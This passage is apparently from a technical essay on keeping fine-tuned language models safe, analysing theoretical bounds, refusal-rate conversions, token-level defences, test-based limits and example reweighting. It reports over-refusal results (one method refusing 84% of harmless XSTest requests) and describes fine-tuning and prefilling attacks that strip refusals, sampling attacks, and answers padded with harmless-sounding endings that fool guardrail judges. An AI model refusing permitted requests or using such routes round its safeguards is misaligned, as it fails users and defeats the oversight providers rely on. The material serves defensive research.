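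Raising λ may cost the customer some performance. The second theorem of Chen and colleagues bounds the capability gap, defined like the safety alignment gap but on the customer's data. The capability gap is at most

λ · Σ (probability of the request in the proxy) · KL(proxy answers ‖ customer's answers),

where the sum includes only requests that occur in both datasets. The proof compares the trained model with one that copies the customer's answers to every request in the customer's data and the proxy's answers to all others. This comparison is fair only if the class of models contains such a hybrid.

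Chen and colleagues call the shared requests context overlap and conclude that less of it makes the trade-off easier. This is compatible with the overlap condition for weighting, which requires the customer's data to contain everything in the reference, because shared requests make the trade-off harder only when the answers conflict. If the customer's data already contain the proxy's answers to those requests, the KL divergence is zero and the overlap does not make the trade-off harder.

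Where the answers conflict, raising λ increases the capability bound but shrinks the penalty term in the safety bound. Suppose a tenth of the proxy's requests also occur in the customer's data, with a KL divergence of 50 nats between the answers. The capability bound is then 5λ nats, and the penalty term is 1,000/λ. Their sum is lowest at about λ = 14, where it is still 141 nats. The provider may want to remove some of the capability the customer loses. In case A, the customer's data include answers to harmful requests, and a model that refuses those requests counts as less capable.

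The third theorem is for a provider who adds no safety data but keeps the fine-tuned parameters within a distance r of the aligned model's. If the average loss on the original safety data can change by at most L nats per unit of distance in that region, then

safety alignment gap after fine-tuning ≤ gap before fine-tuning + L · r.

This follows from the definition of L. It holds for every model in the region, regardless of what data the provider trained it on or how the provider weighted that data. But L is hard to find. Testing a few nearby models gives only a lower bound on L, since some untested direction may be worse, and Chen and colleagues don't report a value for L.

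They also prove that fine-tuning within the region improves performance on the customer's task by an amount that depends on the gradient of the task loss. The theorem's statement omits a necessary condition, which is that r must be large enough to allow the proof's step of a certain length towards lower loss. Without this condition, the theorem would imply an improvement even when r is close to zero and the model can barely change.

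### Experiments with general instructions as safety data

Chen and colleagues tested these predictions on the base version of Llama-2-7B, which Meta had not trained to follow instructions or refuse requests. They first trained the whole model on Orca, a collection of general instructions, such as summarising and reasoning tasks, with answers from GPT-4. Orca served as the original safety data. They then fine-tuned a LoRA adapter with about 8.4 million parameters on another dataset, varying the penalty strength from 0.1 to 0.9 to compare safety and capability. They measured the safety alignment gap by comparing the model's loss on 20,000 Orca training examples before and after fine-tuning.

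The clearest test compared two proxies, Alpaca and Alpaca-GPT-4, which differ only in their answers. Alpaca's answers came from text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, while Alpaca-GPT-4's came from GPT-4, as Orca's did. The gap was smaller with Alpaca-GPT-4 than with Alpaca at every penalty strength above zero, and smaller still when Orca itself was the proxy. The difference between the two Alpaca versions supports the part of the theorem about similar answers.

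The evidence on context overlap is weaker. With Orca as the proxy, the capability gap was smallest for Commitpackft, a dataset of code changes whose requests have little in common with Orca's. Alpaca, which resembles Orca more, had a larger gap. But code and general instructions differ in many other ways, any of which could affect how easily a small adapter learns the task. Penalising distance from the original parameters instead of adding data could keep the safety alignment gap small, but the model learned less of the new task.

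These are reasonable tests of how the bounds behave, because the theorems treat safety data as just another distribution of requests and answers. They don't test safety itself, because the study did not measure how often any model refused a harmful request, and the "safety" loss mostly measured how well the model still imitated GPT-4 on ordinary tasks. Chen and colleagues also didn't compare the measured gaps with numerical values of the bounds. With C = 500, the penalty term at the strengths they used would have been between 1,100 and 10,000 nats.

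### When the weighted data are all there is

The first theorem of Chen and colleagues needs a separate safety dataset, and a provider who only reweights the customer's data has none. Their method of proof still gives a bound for this case. Let W be the weighted data, scaled to be a probability distribution, and suppose again that every log-loss lies between 0 and C. Moving from Q to W changes the trained model's average loss by at most C times the total variation between them. On W, the trained model does at least as well as the ideal model for Q. Moving the ideal model from W back to Q costs at most the same amount again. The trained model's average loss on Q therefore exceeds the lowest possible by at most

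2C · (total variation between W and Q).

The bound no longer has a penalty term because the model doesn't have to fit any data other than W. The total variation must cover requests and answers jointly. With C = 500, the bound is 1,000 nats times the total variation.

| Case | Total variation without weights | Bound in nats | Total variation with exact weights | Bound in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
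| A | 0.10 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| A, with refusals as half of Q | 0.50 | 500 | 0.50 | 500 |
| C | 0.50 | 500 | 0.50 | 500 |

In case A, exact weights reduce the bound from 100 nats to zero. If the weights are slightly wrong, so that each harmful example keeps a tenth of the weight of a harmless one, harmful examples make up 1.1% of W and the bound is 11 nats. The true gap may have been zero even without weights, because a flexible model can learn the harmful answers without changing its answers to harmless requests.

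The zero in case A also depends on treating the 5,000 examples as the whole distribution. If Q is instead the wider distribution the harmless examples came from, the total variation between the file and Q is close to 1, and the bound is vacuous.

In case C, the bound is 500 nats with or without weights, which is the largest loss the assumptions allow. A more careful analysis lowers the bound to 250 nats, because the loss can be large only on the refusals, which make up half of Q. A proof that uses only the training objective cannot give a much lower bound, because every model that reproduces the customer's harmless answers minimises the weighted loss equally well, whether it refuses all harmful requests or none, and the bound has to hold for both.

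Of the theorems above, only the parameter-distance theorem uses the fact that the model refused harmful requests before fine-tuning. For a given r, its guarantee is the same whether or not the data are reweighted, so reweighting could improve the guarantee only by keeping the model closer to its starting parameters.

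## Does a bound on loss limit the fall in refusals?

A provider with a bound on the safety alignment gap still has to work out how often the fine-tuned model will refuse. Converting this bound from nats to a refusal rate takes a few lines of mathematics, but the result is useful only if the gap is far smaller than the domain-adaptation theorems can guarantee.

### From nats to refusals

The gap equals the average KL divergence of the reference answers from the model's. Pinsker's inequality limits the total variation between two distributions to √(KL/2), and the probability of a refusal can't differ by more than the total variation. For each request, the model's probability of refusing is therefore at most √(KL/2) below the reference's. The average of the square roots can't exceed the square root of the average, so over all requests

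refusal rate in the reference − refusal rate of the model ≤ √(gap/2).

A gap of 0.02 nats allows the refusal rate to fall by up to 10 percentage points, and a gap of 0.5 nats allows up to 50. A gap of 2 nats allows a fall of 100 points, so it sets no limit. These falls are relative to the refusal rate of the reference answers, which may differ from the aligned model's own rate.

Pinsker's inequality is nearly exact when the reference refuses about half the time. A fall from 55% to 45%, for instance, corresponds to a divergence of at least 0.02 nats. But a safe reference should refuse every harmful request, and in that case a better inequality is available. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *ThinkSafe*, derive it for answers that a safety filter accepts, and the same algebra works for refusals. If r is the model's probability of refusing a request, then

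KL = −ln r + (divergence of the reference's refusals from the model's refusals).

The last term compares only the wording of the refusals and is never negative, so r is at least e^(−KL). The model therefore fails to refuse at most a fraction 1 − e^(−gap) of harmful requests.

| Gap on harmful requests, in nats | Largest fall by Pinsker's inequality | Largest fall if the reference always refuses |
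|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 10 points | 2 points |
| 0.095 | 22 points | 9 points |
| 0.5 | 50 points | 39 points |
| 2 | 100 points | 86 points |

The second row is the idealised model of case A, trained on refusals with λ = 1. It complied with 9.1% of harmful requests, exactly the most that the better inequality allows. (If the reference refuses only some of the time, the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, which *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024) sets beside Pinsker's, limits the fall to √(1 − e^(−KL)), or 93 points at 2 nats. Pinsker's is the tighter of the two up to 1.594 nats, according to *On f-Divergences* (2018).)

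The guarantees from the previous section are far from this range. Under the theorem of Chen and colleagues, with a perfect proxy and losses of up to 500 nats, the provider would need a λ of about 9,500 to limit the fall to 10 points. For weighted data without a separate safety set, the same limit would require a total variation of at most about 0.0001 between the weighted data and Q. Both figures assume that the gap is averaged over harmful requests only. If harmless requests make up half of Q, the gap on the harmful half can be twice the average, so an average gap of 0.5 nats over Q allows a fall of 63 points.

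Two recent defences have similar theorems. *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026) uses Pinsker's inequality to limit the average change in refusals of harmful requests to C√ε, where ε limits how far the activity of selected internal circuits diverges from the aligned model's. A provider would need a value for the constant C to calculate this limit. *Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* (2025) trains with a guardrail, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. Its theorem limits the rise in harmful answers to √(2 · KL) plus the guardrail's worst miss rate, where KL is the divergence of the fine-tuned model from the aligned one. But Pinsker's inequality alone gives a limit of √(KL/2), which is half of the first term, with no guardrail term. This limit holds for any model, however the provider trained it. The hard part is keeping the divergence small, and the theorem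 doesn't prove that the training method does this.

### Which requests the average covers

A model can have a low average gap and still fail severely on a few requests, as in Entesari and Fazlyab's construction. Suppose that one in 200 of the harmful requests in Q asks about nerve agents, and the average gap on harmful requests is 0.02 nats. If the model matches the reference on everything else, the divergence on the nerve-agent requests can be 4 nats, which allows the model to answer 98% of them. The refusal rate across all harmful requests would fall by only half a percentage point. With an average gap of 0.5 nats, the model could answer 99% of the requests in a group that makes up a tenth of the total.

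The bound also weakens quickly when users send different requests from those in Q. If no request is more than M times as common among the new requests as in Q, the gap on the new requests is at most M times as large as on Q. For example, if attackers use only a style of phrasing that makes up 2% of Q, then M is 50. A gap of 0.02 nats could become 1 nat, and harmful compliance could reach 63%. If Q doesn't contain the phrasing at all, there is no bound. The overlap condition must therefore also hold between the reference and the requests that people send.

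The measured fall in refusals can depend greatly on where the test requests come from. In *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics problems mixed with 10% harmful examples. One of the defences they tested keeps the first tokens of each answer close to the aligned model's. With this defence, the fine-tuned model complied with 11% of the harmful requests in the StrongREJECT benchmark, 31% of those in JailbreakBench and 80% of those in HarmBench, up from 2%, 3% and 7% before fine-tuning.

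The conversion also assumes that the service samples each answer from the model's unaltered probabilities. A service that always picks the most likely token turns a 55% chance of an affirmative opening into a certainty. Users can also repeat a request, and if the model complies 2% of the time, someone who asks 50 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one answer. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, tested an attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat that samples answers under varied settings. The attack succeeded on 55% of the 330 harmful instructions in the HEx-PHI benchmark, although the model complied with at most 1.5% of them under ordinary conditions.

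### The first few tokens

Log-loss is computed over every token of an answer, but the first few tokens largely determine whether an aligned model refuses. Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment. On the harmful instructions in HEx-PHI, 96% of Llama-2-7B-Chat's answers began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base version of Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 69% of the instructions. When the researchers started its answers with "I cannot", the rate fell to 16%, and with "I apologize, but I cannot" it fell to 2%. When they gave the aligned model the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it produced harmful content in 42% of cases.

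Fine-tuning can change these opening tokens quickly. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful requests with compliant answers. The loss and gradients were largest at the first few positions, where the model's predictions also moved furthest from the aligned model's. The fine-tuned model's rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22% after two gradient steps, 76% after four and 88% after six.

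The loss over a whole answer can therefore move in the opposite direction from the refusal rate. For example, the first token of a 100-token refusal may determine whether the model refuses.

| | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the first token | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| Probability of each later token | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Total loss in nats | 10.4 | 5.8 |
| Average loss per token | 0.104 | 0.058 |
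| Chance that the model refuses | 99% | 50% |

The total and average loss both fall by almost half because the model has become better at finishing a refusal, but the chance that it starts one also falls by almost half. This is consistent with the conversion, which limits the fall in refusals by the size of the remaining gap, regardless of whether the loss has risen or fallen.

The conversion from loss to refusals is also valid only for the total gap over the answer, not the average per token. Suppose the model matches the reference perfectly except at the first token, where it refuses half the time and the reference always refuses. The total gap is ln 2, or 0.69 nats, and the better inequality correctly allows a fall of 50 points. Averaged over a 100-token answer, the gap is 0.0069 nats. A provider who put this figure into Pinsker's inequality would wrongly conclude that refusals had fallen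 by at most 6 points.

The total, by contrast, can be large even when refusals have not fallen. A model that refuses every harmful request, but in different words from the reference, can be 40 nats from it, and the conversion then gives no useful limit on the fall in refusals.

### Protecting the tokens that matter

If a few tokens decide the outcome, a defence could protect those and leave the rest free to learn the customer's task. Qi and colleagues do this by multiplying each token's gradient by

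2 / (1 + ρ^β),

where ρ is the token's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the aligned model. The constant β is 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 after that. When a token has become seven times as likely as it was under the aligned model, its weight is 0.55 in the first position, 0.04 in the next four and 0.90 later on. Unlike density ratios, these weights change during training and differ within a single answer.

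After training on the 100 harmful examples, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers to 4.6% of the test instructions with this constraint and 88.9% without it. On a harmless summarisation dataset, the constraint lowered the rate of harmful answers from 23.4% to 3.2% and barely affected the quality of the summaries. It reduced performance more on a set of mathematics problems, where accuracy fell from 41.7% to 37.4%.

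Later tests were less favourable. *Shape it Up!* fine-tuned the smaller Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on entirely harmful data. With the constraint on the first five tokens, 52% of the model's answers to harmful requests were safe. The figure was 79% when examples flagged by a guardrail were dropped instead, and 89% with the paper's own method, which uses the guardrail to score each answer piece by piece. The constraint also failed when the harmful training answers began with a safe-sounding passage longer than five tokens. With such data, ordinary fine-tuning produces a model that refuses at first and then answers anyway, so a test that checks only the opening words would count its answers as refusals.

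Wang and colleagues choose tokens by identity instead of position. They compared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with its base version on refusals of harmful requests and kept the 50 tokens whose probability safety training had raised most. These included "I", "cannot" and "assistant". Making these tokens more likely in the base model lowered its harmful compliance from 33.5% to 0.5%, while doing the same for random tokens had almost no effect. Blocking these 50 tokens raised harmful compliance only to 41.5%.

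During fine-tuning, their method penalises changes in the probabilities of these tokens. The data match case A in size and composition. When the harmless task was sorting news articles by topic, compliance on HarmBench was 95% after ordinary fine-tuning and 13.5% with the method, at almost the same accuracy. The choice of tokens explains only part of this improvement. Penalising changes to the entire vocabulary left compliance at 73%, and restricting the penalty to the 50 tokens lowered it only to 69%. Giving more weight to the most important tokens brought it to 51.5%. The largest drop, to 10.5%, came from changing the target of the penalty. The researchers mixed in the aligned model's predictions made without seeing the request, since a harmful request followed by the start of a harmful answer makes even an aligned model less inclined to refuse. (A final adjustment, which raised compliance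 on HarmBench slightly, lowered it on StrongREJECT.)

These results support the idea that some tokens matter far more than others for refusals, but they don't provide a guarantee. They also suggest that protecting a fixed set of positions or words is not enough when the training data are designed to get around it.

### Refusing harmless requests

A model that refuses every request satisfies any limit on the fall in refusals, and if Q contains only harmful requests, its gap can also be zero. Including harmless requests and their answers in Q makes that model's loss very large. But a model that wrongly refuses only harmless requests that look dangerous may still go undetected if Q contains few of them.

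Lee and colleagues compared several ways of restoring refusals to reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. One method trained the models on direct refusals without intermediate steps. On the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, it cut the rate of harmful answers on StrongREJECT from 66% to 12%, the lowest rate of any method tested. But the model also refused 84% of the harmless requests in XSTest, a benchmark for excessive caution, up from 5% before training. The researchers' own method, which trains a model on safe answers that the model itself generated, left the rate of harmful answers at 34% but led the model to refuse only 6% of the harmless requests.

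The conversion can also cover harmless requests. For any score between 0 and 1, such as whether an answer is correct, Lee and colleagues show that the change is at most √(gap/2) plus the share of the original model's answers that the safety filter rejects. For Qwen3-0.6B, the filter rejected 1.1% of the answers to harmless requests, so a gap of 0.02 nats on those requests would limit the change to about 11 percentage points. As with refusals, the limit applies only to an average over requests like those in the data.

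### Testing the finished model

A provider can avoid converting a bound on loss into a bound on refusals by sending harmful requests to the finished model and counting how many it fails to refuse. If the model fails on a share p of such requests, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. When the tests find no failures, setting this expression to 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95% upper limit on p.

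| Independent test requests | Upper limit with no failures | Upper limit with three failures |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1.0% | 2.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.26% |
| 30,000 | 0.010% | 0.026% |

The limit needs no assumption about the training data, the weights or the number of parameters. It is also much tighter than Hoeffding's inequality, the standard bound for an average, which gives 7.1% for 300 tests without a failure. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) explains that Hoeffding's inequality follows from applying Pinsker's inequality to a sharper bound in terms of KL divergence. With no failures, the sharper bound gives the same 1% as the calculation above.

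Reaching the same conclusion from log-loss would take far more data. To show that the model fails on at most 1% of requests, the provider would have to establish that the gap is at most 0.01 nats. If the losses on individual refusals have a standard deviation of 10 nats, estimating their average with a standard error of 0.005 nats takes 4 million examples. The provider would also have to know the lowest possible loss to the same precision. Chen and colleagues approximate it with a trained model, which may be several nats above the minimum.

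Direct tests of refusal also produce averages, which can hide a high failure rate in one category of request. HEx-PHI has 30 instructions in each of 11 categories. If these were independent draws from the requests that users send, and a model refused all 330, we could say with 95% confidence that its overall failure rate was at most 0.9%. The limit for a single category would be 9.5%, and it would rise to 16.5% if all 11 limits had to hold together with the same confidence. However, benchmark instructions are not random draws from a service's traffic, and a hundred paraphrases of one request provide much less information than a hundred different requests.

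The result also depends on the judge that decides which answers are harmful. *Shape it Up!* found that the guardrail Llama Guard 3 8B missed 18% of a dataset containing only harmful examples. If it missed the same share of a model's harmful answers, 300 tests with no flagged answers would give a limit of 1.2% instead of 1.0%. That correction is small, but a judge's miss rate can change with the style of the answers. Another guardrail, Granite Guardian 3.1 2B, missed 3% of the same dataset at first and 34% after the researchers added a harmless-sounding ending to every answer. Fine-tuning can teach a model to write such endings, so a provider should have people check a sample of the answers that the judge passes.

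For the same reasons, many published results are less precise than they look. In *SafeGrad*, Yi, Li and colleagues (2025) penalise divergence from the aligned model's full predictions on safety examples, because they consider the log-loss on target refusals too sparse a signal. They also remove the part of each training update that conflicts with this penalty. With 10% harmful data, Llama Guard 3 8B flagged 39 of 1,000 test answers as harmful, compared with 167 when they only mixed safety examples into the data. The flagged rate is therefore 3.9%, with an upper limit of 5.1% after allowing for sampling error. If the judge also missed 18% of harmful answers and raised no false alarms, the upper limit on the rate of harmful answers would be 6.2%.

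Finally, the provider must not use the test requests to choose the model. If it tests 20 versions on the same 300 requests and releases one with no failures, the limit on that version's failure rate, adjusted for this choice, is 2.0%, twice the limit for a single version. The limit applies only to the released model, because another training run on the same data can produce a different failure rate.

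## Do example weights change what a large network learns?

The bounds for weighted data apply to a model that minimises the weighted loss, and they help a provider only if different weights lead to different models. A network that can fit every example may end up nearly the same under any set of nonzero weights. The weights do matter in short training runs, but no theorem predicts by how much.

### Why positive weights can stop mattering

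The weighted loss is a sum of non-negative terms w · ℓ, so a model that brings every ℓ close to zero nearly minimises the sum for any choice of positive weights. In case B, a model that reproduces all 5,000 answers has a weighted loss near zero whether each refusal has weight 50 or weight 1. Weights affect the minimum only when fitting some examples better means fitting others worse. This happens when a straight line is fitted to a curve, or when the training data contain two different answers to the same request.

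An example with a weight of zero is different, because the model can have any loss on it. But if the estimated weights in case A give each harmful example a hundredth of the weight of a harmless one, a large enough network, trained for long enough, would still learn the harmful answers in full.

Until then, the weights control how fast the model learns each example. Take a linear model with squared loss, trained on examples that share no features. After training time t, the remaining error on an example with weight w is e^(−wt) of what it was at the start. With the weights from case B, this gives:

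| Training time | Error left without weights | Error left on refusals (weight 50) | Error left on everything else (weight 0.505) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 0.7% | 95% |
| 1 | 37% | almost 0% | 60% |
| 10 | 0.005% | almost 0% | 0.6% |

At time 0.1, the weighted model has learned the refusals and little else. By time 10, both models have learned nearly everything.

Real examples share features, but training can still end at the same parameters whatever the example weights. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) proves this for linear models with more parameters than examples. (ERM, or empirical risk minimisation, is ordinary unweighted training.) With squared loss, each training step adds a linear combination of the training inputs to the parameters, so the parameters can only differ from their starting values by such a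 combination. If the inputs are linearly independent, exactly one set of parameters reachable in this way fits all the examples. The weights change the path training takes, but if the training error goes to zero, the parameters converge to that set.

The result holds even if the weights change during training, as long as they settle at positive values and the learning rate is small. Zhai and colleagues extend it to very wide neural networks, where the eventual difference between the weighted and unweighted models' predictions shrinks at least as fast as one over the fourth root of the width. They also tested the linear version on six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. Ordinary training, training with fixed weights and a method that adapts the weights all converged to the same parameters.

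Log-loss never reaches zero, so the parameters keep growing. Let m be the margin, the model's log-odds for the right one of two answers. For large m the loss is about e^(−m), and multiplying it by w gives e^(−(m − ln w)). A weight of 50 therefore has the same effect on the loss as lowering the margin by 3.9 units. In case B, the weights favor refusals over everything else by ln(50/0.505), or 4.6 units. If the examples shared no features, the margins would be about 10.8 for refusals and 6.2 for everything else at time 1,000, and 17.7 and 13.1 at time 1,000,000. The gap stays constant, so it becomes a smaller fraction of the margins as they grow. For linear models, Zhai and colleagues prove that the parameters converge in direction to the classifier with the largest possible minimum margin, which doesn't depend on the weights.

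This convergence is slow because margins grow only with the logarithm of training time. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) had already analysed the fading effect formally in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*. According to *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?*, they also proved a generalisation bound that suggests weighting can still help.

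### What happened over hundreds of epochs

These theorems followed experiments by Byrd and Lipton, published in 2019 as *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*. They trained an image classifier on 5,000 cats and 5,000 dogs for 1,000 epochs (passes through the data). Across runs, they varied the relative weight of the two classes from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network labelled as dogs. By the end, the weights had no clear effect on that number.

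Networks trained with different example weights also came to agree on individual images. Each weighting's label for a test image was the majority vote of networks trained from nine random starts, and on average 82% of the weightings gave the same label. Networks with the same example weights but different random starts agreed 78% of the time. The vote removes some randomness from the 82% figure, but there is no sign that the example weights had a larger effect than the random start.

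Byrd and Lipton found the same pattern in text when they fine-tuned BERT, an early language model from Google, to judge whether two sentences have the same meaning. With the more extreme weights, its predictions took more than 100 epochs to settle, while practitioners typically fine-tune BERT for three or four.

L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters, and batch normalisation, which rescales the activity inside a network, preserved part of the effect of the example weights. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not. Stopping early also preserves the effect, since the example weights matter most at the beginning of training. But Byrd and Lipton objected that a weight's influence then depends on the penalty or the stopping time, which have nothing to do with the distributions the weight is supposed to correct for. This is a problem for a provider who wants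 a guarantee, because a density ratio of 50 has an exact meaning in the change-of-measure identity, but its effect on the trained model depends on unrelated settings.

Zhai and colleagues similarly show that regularisation penalising distance from the starting parameters must be strong enough to worsen the fit to the training data, or a wide network's predictions will stay close to those of an ordinarily trained one. If the training loss still falls below a small value ε, the two sets of predictions differ by at most roughly a constant times √ε.

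When Byrd and Lipton removed images of one class, the network labelled more test images as the other class. This effect lasted, and weighting the loss did not correct the imbalance. Results for a method that both selects and weights examples are therefore hard to interpret without an ablation that separates the two steps.

Weights can also help large networks when the training labels are wrong. Fang and colleagues gave 40% of the images in ImageNet, a standard image dataset, random wrong labels. Their method re-estimates the weights in every batch using 20,000 correctly labelled images, and its best version reached 65.9% accuracy, compared with 57.7% for ordinary training. This is consistent with the theorems, because the method can lower a mislabelled image's weight to zero, which amounts to deleting it. Byrd and Lipton's weights made little difference even when 5% of the images had wrong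 labels, but they gave every image in a class the same weight, so the weights couldn't target individual mistakes.

### When unweighted training is already the best choice

There is also a statistical argument against weighting, and it does not depend on the network fitting every example. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* considers a class of models that contains the true relationship between inputs and answers. It proves that under covariate shift, with enough examples, the excess loss of ordinary training on the target is at most a constant times

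Tr(I_Q · I_P⁻¹) · ln(d/δ) / n.

Here d is the number of parameters, n is the number of training examples and δ is the failure probability, up to a factor of two. The Fisher information matrix I_P measures how precisely data from P determine each parameter, and the Fisher information matrix I_Q measures how much an error in each parameter raises the loss on Q. Tr is the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries of the product. A matching lower bound shows that no method can do better in the worst case, apart from constant and logarithmic factors. The bound does not involve weights, and it allows the density ratio to be unbounded.

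Linear regression shows how large the advantage can be. Suppose there are 100 input features, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the target's mean is 10 units away from the training data's. This shift raises the trace from 100 to 200, so the bound only doubles. The KL divergence between the two input distributions is 50 nats, so by the rule of Chatterjee and Diaconis, weighting would need about e⁵⁰, or 5 × 10²¹, examples. The theorem for ordinary training requires at least hundreds of thousands of examples here, up to constant and logarithmic factors.

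Ordinary training does so well because the same relationship holds everywhere, which makes every example informative about it. Weighting wastes much of this information. In case B, it reduces 5,000 examples to an effective sample size of 198.

Shimodaira showed that weighting can be necessary if the model class does not contain the truth. The paper's bound for weighted training requires a limit on the density ratio. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* shows that weights can also be necessary for flexible models whose complexity can grow with the data, if they still can't represent the truth. It also explains why weights matter less for very large models, which can come close to the truth under both distributions.

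Large language models can represent a great variety of relationships, so this might seem to settle the matter against weighting. But the theorem applies poorly to the three cases:

- In the version of case A where the reference refuses the 500 harmful requests, covariate shift fails. Ordinary training is then an efficient way to learn the wrong answers.
- Case B satisfies covariate shift, but the theorem requires a loss with a single minimum and a sample that grows with the number of parameters. An adapter with 8.4 million parameters and 5,000 examples meets neither condition.
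- In case C, some combinations of parameters may affect refusals without affecting the loss on the customer's data. The trace is then infinite.

### Which regime does adapter training resemble?

Providers often fine-tune chat models for only one to three epochs. At 200 tokens per answer, 5,000 examples contain about a million tokens, fewer than the parameters in many adapters. Such an adapter might eventually fit all of them, but training usually stops long before that. Fine-tuning therefore resembles the early part of Byrd and Lipton's experiments, when the example weights had the most influence. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* adds that when training is finite, the effect of the weights on the generalisation bound depends on how they change the margin and how well they balance source and target.

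The effect is different when training starts from an aligned model, because the model has already learned to refuse. When a model gives a token probability p, the gradient of the log-loss with respect to that token's score has size 1 − p. If the first token of a refusal has probability 0.99, the gradient is only 0.01, and a weight of 50 raises it to 0.5, the same as for an unweighted token with probability 0.5. If training on the other examples lowers that probability to 0.9, the weighted gradient grows to 5. The 50 refusals in case B would therefore have a modest effect until the model became less likely to refuse, and would then strongly counteract that change.

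The upweighted refusals would counteract a shift toward answering harmful requests only until the model memorised them. With a weight of 50, one epoch trains the model on each refusal about as much as 50 ordinary epochs would, so the refusals' gradients could soon vanish even if the model was starting to answer other harmful requests.

### Reweighting and rewriting the same examples

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide direct evidence on language models in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*. They fine-tuned OLMo2-7B, an open model that had not yet learned to follow instructions, for one epoch on 64,000 examples from a public instruction dataset. For each example, they calculated an influence score, which predicts how a tiny increase in the example's weight would change the probability of refusals on 300 harmful prompts. They then picked the 1,600 examples (2.5%) with the highest scores,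 which should support refusal, and the 1,600 with the lowest, which should weaken it. For comparison, they picked other examples at random.

They retrained the model several times, each time either doubling the weights of the chosen examples, deleting the examples, or replacing their answers with stock refusals or stock phrases of agreement. On HarmBench, where a higher score means safer answers, the model trained on the unchanged data scored 0.841.

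| Change to the 1,600 examples | Predicted to support refusal | Predicted to weaken refusal | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight doubled | 0.816 | 0.863 | 0.853 |
| Deleted | 0.825 | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| Answers rewritten as refusals | 0.859 | 0.838 | 0.844 |
| Answers rewritten as agreement | 0.416 | 0.584 | 0.631 |

Doubling the weights had small effects, in the opposite direction to the predictions. The reported scores are consistent with a test of 320 prompts, which would give each score a standard error of about 0.02, so most of the differences in the first two rows could be noise. Rewriting answers as agreement had a large effect even when the examples were chosen at random.

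Rewriting answers as refusals did little on HarmBench, where its best score was below the 0.863 from doubling the weights of supposedly harmful examples. It did more on WildJailbreak, a set of prompts designed to get around refusals. Rewriting the examples predicted to support refusal raised the WildJailbreak score from 0.792 to 0.880, while doubling their weights lowered it to 0.779. However, the rewriting also made the model more overcautious, lowering its score on XSTest, the benchmark for excessive caution, from 0.516 to 0.252.

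Luo and colleagues' main experiments studied abstention, which means declining to answer questions that have no known answer. Across four models, doubling the weights of examples or deleting them again had weak and inconsistent effects. Using other weights, or changing 800 or 3,200 examples instead of 1,600, didn't produce a consistent pattern either. The effect of rewriting examples generally grew with the number rewritten.

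The theorems about long training can't explain these results, because the models saw each example only once. A simpler explanation is that doubling an example's weight doubles a gradient that may already be small, whereas replacing its answer changes the gradient's direction. The dataset also contained other safety examples that could make up for the deleted ones.

This is weaker evidence against density-ratio weights than it may seem. Doubling the weight of 2.5% of the data raises its share of the total weight to only 4.9%, whereas the weights in case B raise the share of refusals from 1% to 50%. Influence scores also don't necessarily pick out refusals. The model was also learning to refuse during this training, while a provider wants an already aligned model to keep refusing.

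### Removing examples instead of weighting them

A July 2026 study by Rosser and Lee tested whether deleting more of the data would work better. They trained an adapter for OLMo-3 7B on 25,000 examples and looked at seven behaviours, including bold formatting, politically liberal answers and telling users that their feelings are valid. For each behaviour, they ranked the examples by how much each seemed to contribute to it, removed the top 10% or 25%, and retrained. They tried several ranking methods, including a language model judge and a probe (a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity).

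For most behaviours, this worked no better than removing examples at random. Only about 0.2% of the examples combined "valid" with a word like "feeling" or "concern", yet removing the top 10% did not make the model validate feelings less. Most of the behaviours also appeared when the researchers trained on coding problems alone. Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had learned the behaviours before fine-tuning, as parts of an assistant persona, and that almost any assistant-like data brings the persona out.

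Some readers objected that the results don't apply to filtering pretraining data, and the researchers accepted this. Another objection was that the model had already seen similar data in an earlier stage, called mid-training. The researchers had repeated the test for two behaviours on a version of the model from before mid-training, and filtering worked somewhat better on it.

A third reader questioned the most surprising result, that stripping bold markers from the training data did not reduce the model's use of bold. In this reader's quick replication, run with the help of Anthropic's Claude, stripping them from the right examples did reduce it. Before fine-tuning, the model in the replication used bold in 69% of its answers, compared with 29% in the original study. The reader warned that the replication might contain subtle errors and that the test questions might have differed.

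Refusal was the exception, because removing the examples that the judge or the probe ranked highest made the model refuse less often. Training on coding problems alone did not increase refusals, but adding the top-ranked quarter of the examples did. This suggests that the model learned to refuse from identifiable examples in this dataset, so a provider who changes which examples the model sees has a better chance of affecting refusals than of affecting most other behaviours.

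Rosser and Lee also tested their methods on a problem closer to case A. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations. Training on the mixture produced emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on bad advice in one narrow area gives harmful answers on unrelated topics. They then used each method to remove 6,000 examples.

| Method of choosing what to remove | Risky examples left | Misaligned answers |
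|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 6,000 | 18.7% |
| Random | 2,981 | 13.9% |
| Influence scores | 1,751 | 12.2% |
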